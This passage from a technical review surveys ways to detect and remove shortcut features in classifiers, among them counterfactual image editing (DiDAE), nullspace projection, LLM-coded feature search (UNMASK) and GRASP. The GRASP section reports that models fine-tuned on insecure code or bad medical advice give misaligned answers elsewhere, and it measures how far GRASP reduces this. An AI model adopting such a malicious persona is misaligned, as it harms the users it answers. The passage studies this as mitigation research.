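Gain = 100 × (AGA after − AGA before)/(100 − AGA before),

with AGA in percent. Here that is 100 × 0.8/3.6 = 22.2. The paper gives 21.6, a difference that rounding explains.

The Gain of 21.6 reflects an improvement no larger than the effect of correcting one photograph's classification. The test images included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier got one of each wrong. Correcting the freight car would raise AGA by 0.9 points, and correcting the passenger car would raise it by 1.5.

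Many of the edits removed the car along with the old scene, leaving an empty track. CFKD gives an edited image its original label, so an empty track could enter the training set labeled "passenger car". Training on such images might weaken the original shortcut by teaching the classifier the opposite one.

The other repairs had more room for improvement. On fireboats, AGA rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, a Gain of 58.4, mostly because the classifier became more accurate on images without a water jet. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards in varied surroundings, AGA rose from 57% to only 64%.

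### One decision for a whole direction

In the original CFKD loop, a teacher judges every edited image. With DiDAE, the teacher can look at a collage of before-and-after pairs for one direction and decide once whether that direction is spurious. The decision applies to every edit along that direction and to every classifier corrected with the same dictionary. For three directions, five classifiers and 200 edits per combination, the teacher makes three decisions instead of 3,000.

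Deciding once per direction instead of once per image did not lower Gain on Square (80.1 versus 79.2), but it lowered Gain on blond hair from 32.7 to 20.9. Directions for faces are harder to separate, so an edit meant to change gender may also change the hair in some pictures, and a single decision cannot accept the good edits while rejecting the bad ones.

### Speed, quality and repair

The next table compares DiDAE with SCE on small networks trained from scratch. The spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the training images for Square and blond hair, and in all of them for Camelyon17. An edit counts as successful if it changes the prediction of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it.

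| Task | Images per second, SCE | Images per second, DiDAE | Successful edits, SCE | Successful edits, DiDAE | Gain, SCE | Gain, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.02 | 47.8 | 92.1% | 81.9% | 90.6 | 77.0 |
| Blond hair | 0.02 | 14.3 | 96.5% | 58.9% | 23.4 | 35.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 43.0% | 58.3% | 22.2 | 35.0 |

At these speeds, SCE takes about 14 hours to generate 1,000 counterfactuals for Square, while DiDAE takes 21 seconds. The advantage is much smaller on Camelyon17, where DiDAE needs about 48 minutes. Both methods also need a trained diffusion model, although the researchers provide one for everyday photographs.

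SCE repairs the Square classifier better. The square and its background occupy separate pixels, which suits SCE because it restores the parts of an image that an edit does not need. On faces, SCE nearly always changed the classifier's prediction, but often by adding masks and textures that did not look like part of a face. A classifier learns little about gender from such pictures, so a high success rate does not guarantee a good repair.

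DiDAE's lead on Camelyon17 is uncertain, because its Gain had a standard deviation of 10 points over four runs and SCE had only one run. The results also depend on how DiDAE recovers an image's noise. In a single-run test, the October method raised Gain on blond hair from 21.3 to 32.7 but lowered it on Square from 88.6 to 79.2. Most of SCE's lead on Square may therefore come from the choice of recovery method.

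### Removing a direction or training on counterfactuals

A seemingly simpler approach is to delete an identified spurious direction from every vector and refit the classifier, much as P-ClArC does. This approach was compared with CFKD on linear classifiers that used the frozen features directly. The January paper reports AGA, which is converted here to Gain.

| Correction | Square | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
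| January, direction removed | 53.4 | 26.2 |
| January, counterfactual training | 71.4 | 38.4 |
| October, direction removed | 53.4 | 22.6 |
| October, counterfactual training | 84.7 | 70.6 |

Counterfactual training performed best in every comparison, and its advantage grew as the generator changed. Each October figure comes from a single run, but differences of 31 and 48 points are large.

The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy in the foundation model, which spreads a concept over several directions. Suppose its vector records the background twice, as b₁ and b₂. If someone deletes b₁, a refitted classifier can still use b₂. A DiDAE edit also starts by changing a single direction, but the decoder then turns the edited vector into a picture with a different background. When the foundation model encodes that picture, both b₁ and b₂ change. Training the classifier on the picture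 with the original label discourages it from using either direction.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Another response to redundancy is to keep deleting directions until none are left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict an annotated concept, such as gender, and scale its weights w to length 1. They then replace every vector x with

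x − (w·x)w,

which removes everything that classifier used. They train another classifier on the result and repeat until a linear classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common value. Finally, they refit the classifier for the main task. CSIB also removes directions in rounds, but it uses the labels of edited inputs to decide what to remove, whereas INLP needs the concept labelled in advance.

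On word vectors, 35 rounds of removing learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender association from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "he" minus "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, which seems to support the redundancy account.

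However, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) hid gender from linear classifiers about as well with a single projection, which removes the direction of the difference between the two groups' average vectors. In the example with two copies of the background, if b₁ and b₂ are always equal, the difference between the grass and sand averages points along b₁ + b₂. Removing that direction leaves only b₁ − b₂, which is always zero.

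Redundancy alone therefore does not explain why removing one direction worked badly for DiDAE. The choice of direction may matter as much. Procrustes alignment forces the gender direction to be perpendicular to the blond-hair direction, even though the two features are correlated in the photographs. The resulting gender direction can therefore deviate from the difference between the averages, and removing it can leave some gender information behind.

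### When the concept and the label are correlated

Removing the difference between averages can also remove much of the information about the animal. In the earlier training set of cows and camels, animal and background match 95% of the time. Let shape s be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let background b be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The average vector (s, b) is then (0.9, 1) for grass and (−0.9, −1) for sand. Removing the direction between them leaves only a multiple of s − 0.9b, which is 0.1 for a cow on grass and −0.1 for a camel on sand. A little noise would therefore make the two most common kinds of photograph indistinguishable.

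INLP also removed information about the main task. Ravfogel and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets in data where 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. INLP cut the gap in accuracy between the two dialects from 45 to 15 points, but overall accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Losing the spurious clue explains only part of that fall, since an ordinary classifier scored 76% on data where the clue was absent.

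Kumar and colleagues showed that projection can even make a sound classifier worse. Suppose a classifier uses only the animal's shape, but the classifier trained to detect the background has weights (0.6, 0.8) on shape and background. After one projection, the shape coordinate becomes

0.64s − 0.48b.

The cow classifier previously ignored the background, but it now outputs 0.16 for a cow on grass and 1.12 for a cow on sand. A second projection would remove the only remaining dimension.

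Their experiments started with classifiers trained on data in which the spurious concept never varied, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. Instead, when used to remove negation from sentence-pair features, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On a synthetic task, stopping the removal when accuracy first fell left the classifier more dependent on the spurious concept than it was at the start. These tests kept the main classifier fixed, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues refit theirs. Refitting can repair some of the damage but cannot restore deleted information.

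Classifiers also need some spurious features to interpret other features. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that using INLP to remove word overlap from sentence-pair features greatly reduced task accuracy. Overlap alone does not show that one sentence implies another, but a classifier may need to know which words the sentences share before it can judge how they differ.

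Newer projections are designed to protect the main task. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the directions for the task and the concept together. In one test with a correlation of 0.9, its worst group accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. INLP scored 58.2% on one of the groups. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. Its advantage over other projections grew as the concept and the task became more correlated.

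The DiDAE papers don't compare counterfactual training with any of these methods, so their results show only that it beats one simple projection, not projection in general. Kumar and colleagues suggest counterfactual examples as an alternative, because with good pairs no one has to find the concept's direction, but they say the examples must be varied enough to cover every aspect of the concept.

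### Editing vectors without making pictures

Counterfactual training can also take place entirely in feature space. Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, shift each training vector by random amounts towards the averages of other classes and keep its original label. The shift is larger when the vector already points towards the other class's weights, which they treat as a sign of a spurious correlation. They derive a loss that approximates the effect of infinitely many shifts, so none have to be sampled and training takes only 5% to 7% longer. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, compared with 90.6% and 87.2% for Group DRO. However, no teacher checks the edits, and moving a cow's vector towards the camel average adds some camel shape as well as some sand, so the method can also weaken features that determine the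 label.

### What stays in the representation

DiDAE, like refitting the final layer, teaches a linear classifier to ignore gender or the background but leaves information about both in the frozen representation. A new classifier trained on skewed data may therefore need its own correction, which would require more counterfactuals and training but could reuse the teacher's decisions about each direction.

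Projection changes the vectors that every later classifier receives, but it does not necessarily remove the concept. After the 35 rounds of INLP, linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, but a small nonlinear network still did so with 85.0% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that newer linear methods have the same limitation. The DiDAE researchers leave repairing the foundation model itself to future work. They suggest fine-tuning it on pairs of original and edited images, with the edits made along directions that a teacher has marked as spurious.

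## Finding and testing shortcuts in text classifiers

DiDAE's candidate features are directions in a vector, so a person has to look at edited pictures to work out what each one means. *UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for spurious features in text and has a language model write each candidate as a line of code. The code returns true or false for any text, so *UNMASK* can use it to count how often a feature occurs with each label, check whether an edit has removed the feature, and sort training examples into groups. Nobody names the features in advance or labels the edited texts.

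### From 625 candidates to ten

The main test was on natural language inference. The researchers gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI training pairs, balanced across entailment, contradiction and neutral, in batches of 40 without the labels. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns that recurred in the texts but seemed irrelevant to the task, each with a description and a line of code. Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty code. Removing duplicates and broken code left 172 candidates.

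Statistical tests then rank the candidates. For example, 53% of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, which is odds of 1.13 to 1. Among the other pairs the share is about 28%, or odds of 0.40 to 1. The ratio of the two, the odds ratio, is 2.86 before rounding. A candidate needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant association with a label, first in 70% of the data and again in the other 30%. The final score averages three numbers:

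- the logarithm of the odds ratio, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
- the share of texts with the feature that have the label
- the share of texts with the label that have the feature.

After grouping features that tend to occur together, *UNMASK* keeps the ten with the highest scores.

### Removing a feature while keeping the label

A feature can correlate with a label in the data without the classifier using it. To test whether the classifier does use it, GPT-4o rewrites texts that have the feature, removing the feature while keeping the true label the same. The code that detects the feature must return false for each rewrite, and Qwen3-32B must give the rewrite the original label without having seen that label.

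If a rewrite fails, GPT-4o tries again, up to three times, with a record of its earlier attempts and why they failed. Its instructions forbid replacing a listed word with a synonym that the code would miss.

For each accepted rewrite, the researchers measure

Δp = p(y | rewritten text) − p(y | original text),

where p is the classifier's probability for y, the label associated with the feature. They conclude that the classifier uses the feature if the average probability falls by more than three points and the fall is statistically significant.

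The premise in their example is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, but that all the stone towers are Hindu and all the domes Buddhist. The hypothesis is that neither kind may take the pagoda form, because no one knows the style. The words "both" and "neither" create the contradiction, but the code responds to other words.

| Feature associated with contradiction | Words that trigger it here |
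|---|---|
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | all, no |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | all, no |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | are, no |
| A listed negation word in the hypothesis | no |

GPT-4o deleted "all" from the premise and changed the hypothesis to say that the temples cannot use the pagoda form because the style is unknown. This removed all four features on the first attempt. The sentences still contradict each other because the premise says that both kinds of temple may use the form.

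All four features depend on the word "no", so removing that word alone would have been enough. The new hypothesis also contains "cannot", a negation missing from the code's list. A classifier that uses any negation as a sign of contradiction might give similar outputs for both versions, so the test could underestimate its reliance on negation.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested the ten highest-ranked features on BERT and RoBERTa, each trained three times on MNLI. The rewrites confirmed nine of the features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three runs of each model. The researchers did not test the other candidates. The table shows five of the ten features.

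| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | used | used |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | used | used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | used | not confirmed |
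| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | not confirmed | not confirmed |

BERT may well use the last feature, which the temple example was meant to illustrate, even though the test did not confirm it. Its estimated effect on BERT is larger than those of two confirmed features, but the estimate comes from only 27 original texts. The researchers calculated that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They nevertheless cite the negative result as evidence that a classifier may ignore a strong correlation.

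The confirmed effects could also be partly due to the rewriting. The original texts come from the classifier's training data and all have the associated label, so the classifier may be more confident about them than about any new text. *UNMASK* does not control for this. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, compares rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, so that both texts carry traces of rewriting.

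Some rewrites also change the label. A reviewer checked 50 accepted inference rewrites and found that 45 clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as one that softened "never" to "rarely". If 10% of rewrites turned contradictions into neutral pairs, and a perfect classifier's probability of contradiction fell by 80 points on each, the average would fall by 8 points, which is as large as the effect measured for negation.

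Two results suggest that these problems don't explain everything. RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed for the fourth feature in the table, even though it received the same rewrites as BERT. When the researchers tested words such as "terrible" in film reviews, the average probability changed by less than one point, and the test confirmed none of the 13 features. The classifier may still use "terrible", because a rewrite that keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words.

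### Whether retraining removes the shortcuts

*UNMASK* uses its rewrites only for testing, whereas Román Jaimes trained on edited pairs. The *UNMASK* code sorts ordinary training examples into groups by feature and label, and existing methods use those groups to correct the classifier.

A version of product of experts worked best on HANS, the test for over-reliance on shared words. It trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the spurious features, which encourages the classifier to learn what those features cannot explain. Refitting the final layer on balanced groups worked best for toxic online comments.

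| Test | Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, accuracy | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| HANS, accuracy | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| SNLI, accuracy | BERT | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| SNLI, accuracy | RoBERTa | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Toxic comments, worst group accuracy | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Toxic comments, worst group accuracy | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

The gain on HANS did not extend to SNLI, and even on HANS, BERT still often relies on the shortcut. Some HANS hypotheses repeat a continuous part of the premise but do not follow from it. For example, "the senators contacted the artists" does not follow from "the people standing near the senators contacted the artists." BERT's accuracy on these hypotheses rose from 1.4% to only 19.3%.

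The rewrites provide a separate measure of shortcut removal, which can improve even as accuracy falls. Refitting BERT's final layer on the inference task reduced the average effect of the rewrites on its output by 62%, but its worst-group accuracy on MNLI, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. A smaller effect is weak evidence that the shortcut was removed, because edits also have less effect on a classifier that becomes less confident on all inputs.

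On toxic comments, the groups defined by code worked about as well as hand-labelled demographic groups, for which Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1%. Testing the features with rewrites added little. Dropping the one feature that failed a stricter test raised BERT's score from 70.7% to 71.8%, which is within the variation between runs. Groups based on the ten most predictive single words scored 64.8%. With product of experts, however, those single words scored 69.3% and *UNMASK*'s features scored 66.0%.

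The shortcuts found in MNLI were mostly known ones, such as word overlap and negation. Papers described them years before GPT-4o, and its training data probably included some of those papers. Finding these shortcuts again is therefore limited evidence that the method can find ones nobody has described.

### Removing a correlation without naming it

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose GRASP, a method for language models that generate text. It uses neither named features nor counterfactuals. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to a malicious persona present in all the training examples, and treat the persona as spurious and the coding as the task.

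The fine-tuning method, LoRA, learns a small update ΔW for each of many weight matrices. GRASP first fine-tunes normally and uses singular value decomposition to find the largest component of each update, uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. It assumes that this component is the spurious part. It then discards the updates and fine-tunes again, replacing each gradient g with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it had already learned along that direction but can hardly learn more.

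This works under three assumptions. The spurious part must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. The spurious push must also be much stronger than the task's, which the researchers expect when the pretrained model would not have associated the persona with the task. If a is the strength of the spurious push, m that of the task and r the number of directions the task uses, the match between uvᵀ and the true spurious direction is at least

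1 − 2m/(a√r),

minus an error that shrinks with more data. A perfect match is 1. If a is five times m and r is 16, the bound is 0.9. If a equals m and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary | GRASP | Task measure | Ordinary | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | Insecure code written | 93.9% | 92.3% |
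| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | Match to training style, 0–5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Mostly right-leaning finance posts | Right-leaning score on politics, 0–1 | 0.473 | 0.397 | Financial content, 0–5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

On insecure code, GRASP also beat a version that found the direction from labelled answers. That version left 3.3% misaligned after two passes through the data. The finance result is weaker. Before any fine-tuning, the model had a political score of 0.336 and a content score of 1.69, so GRASP undid only part of the damage.

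Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test classifiers, where the assumptions may fail. For example, a linear layer that separates cows from camels with one score has a single row of weights, so its update has only one component. That component contains both the animal and the background, so GRASP would block both.

In larger models, the largest component could be the task itself. It was on average 2.3 times the size of the next component in the medical experiments and 2.8 times in the finance experiments, so one direction dominates, but it may not be spurious. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether it is, which brings back some of the human judgment the method was meant to avoid.

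### What a human label would add

These methods need no human labels, so they are cheap and can examine features that nobody thought to annotate. One run of *UNMASK* on MNLI costs about $10 in model fees. But neither method uses outside evidence that a feature is spurious. GRASP relies on the size of a component, and *UNMASK* relies on GPT-4o's initial classification of a pattern as irrelevant to the task.

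That opinion can be wrong. Six of the ten features *UNMASK* found in toxic comments involve religion, race or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. But the feature with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Rewriting comments to remove them lowered the probability of toxicity that BERT predicted by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person might have left this feature off the list.

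### When one language model checks another

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied which language models reliably judge edits meant to change a label. They compared 15 judges with 90 people. The judges that agreed best with people were unrelated to the editing model and had not been fine-tuned on the task, which supports *UNMASK*'s choice of two developers. Even the best judges differed from people by about 23 points on average.

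On SNLI, people marked every edit they checked as changing the label, while the judges marked only 38% to 86% of edits that way, depending on the models. In *UNMASK*, a judge that misses label changes would accept bad rewrites.

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often.

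Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much this reduces the value of extra judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges, made by giving five open models two kinds of prompt each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.4. Pairing a leading model with a small open one gave a correlation of only 0.07, so a mixed pair like *UNMASK*'s may be more independent than two leading models. These judges were choosing the better of two responses, however, not labelling sentence pairs.

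The editor or judge may rely on the same shortcut as the classifier. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it reached 67.3% on the altered pairs. Newer models may do better, but *UNMASK*'s main experiments used GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

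Training a classifier on generated text does not always strengthen a shortcut it shares with the generator. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used Llama-2-7B as both generator and classifier. Hypotheses made entirely of words from the premise were more than twice as common in the generated pairs as in MNLI. But the share of those pairs labelled entailment rose only from 90% to 92%, and training on the generated data did not consistently lower accuracy on HANS. When they selected pairs that followed the shortcut, accuracy on the HANS examples that contradict it fell towards zero.

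In *UNMASK*, a shortcut shared by the classifier and Qwen3-32B would distort the test instead. If Qwen3-32B relied on negation to recognize contradictions, it would reject some good rewrites that remove the negation but keep the contradiction, and accept more of those that keep another negative word, such as "cannot". The classifier would react less to the accepted rewrites, so the test could miss the shortcut. The human audit could not reveal this because it covered only accepted rewrites. Having people label a sample of the rejected rewrites would show how often Qwen3-32B rejects good ones.
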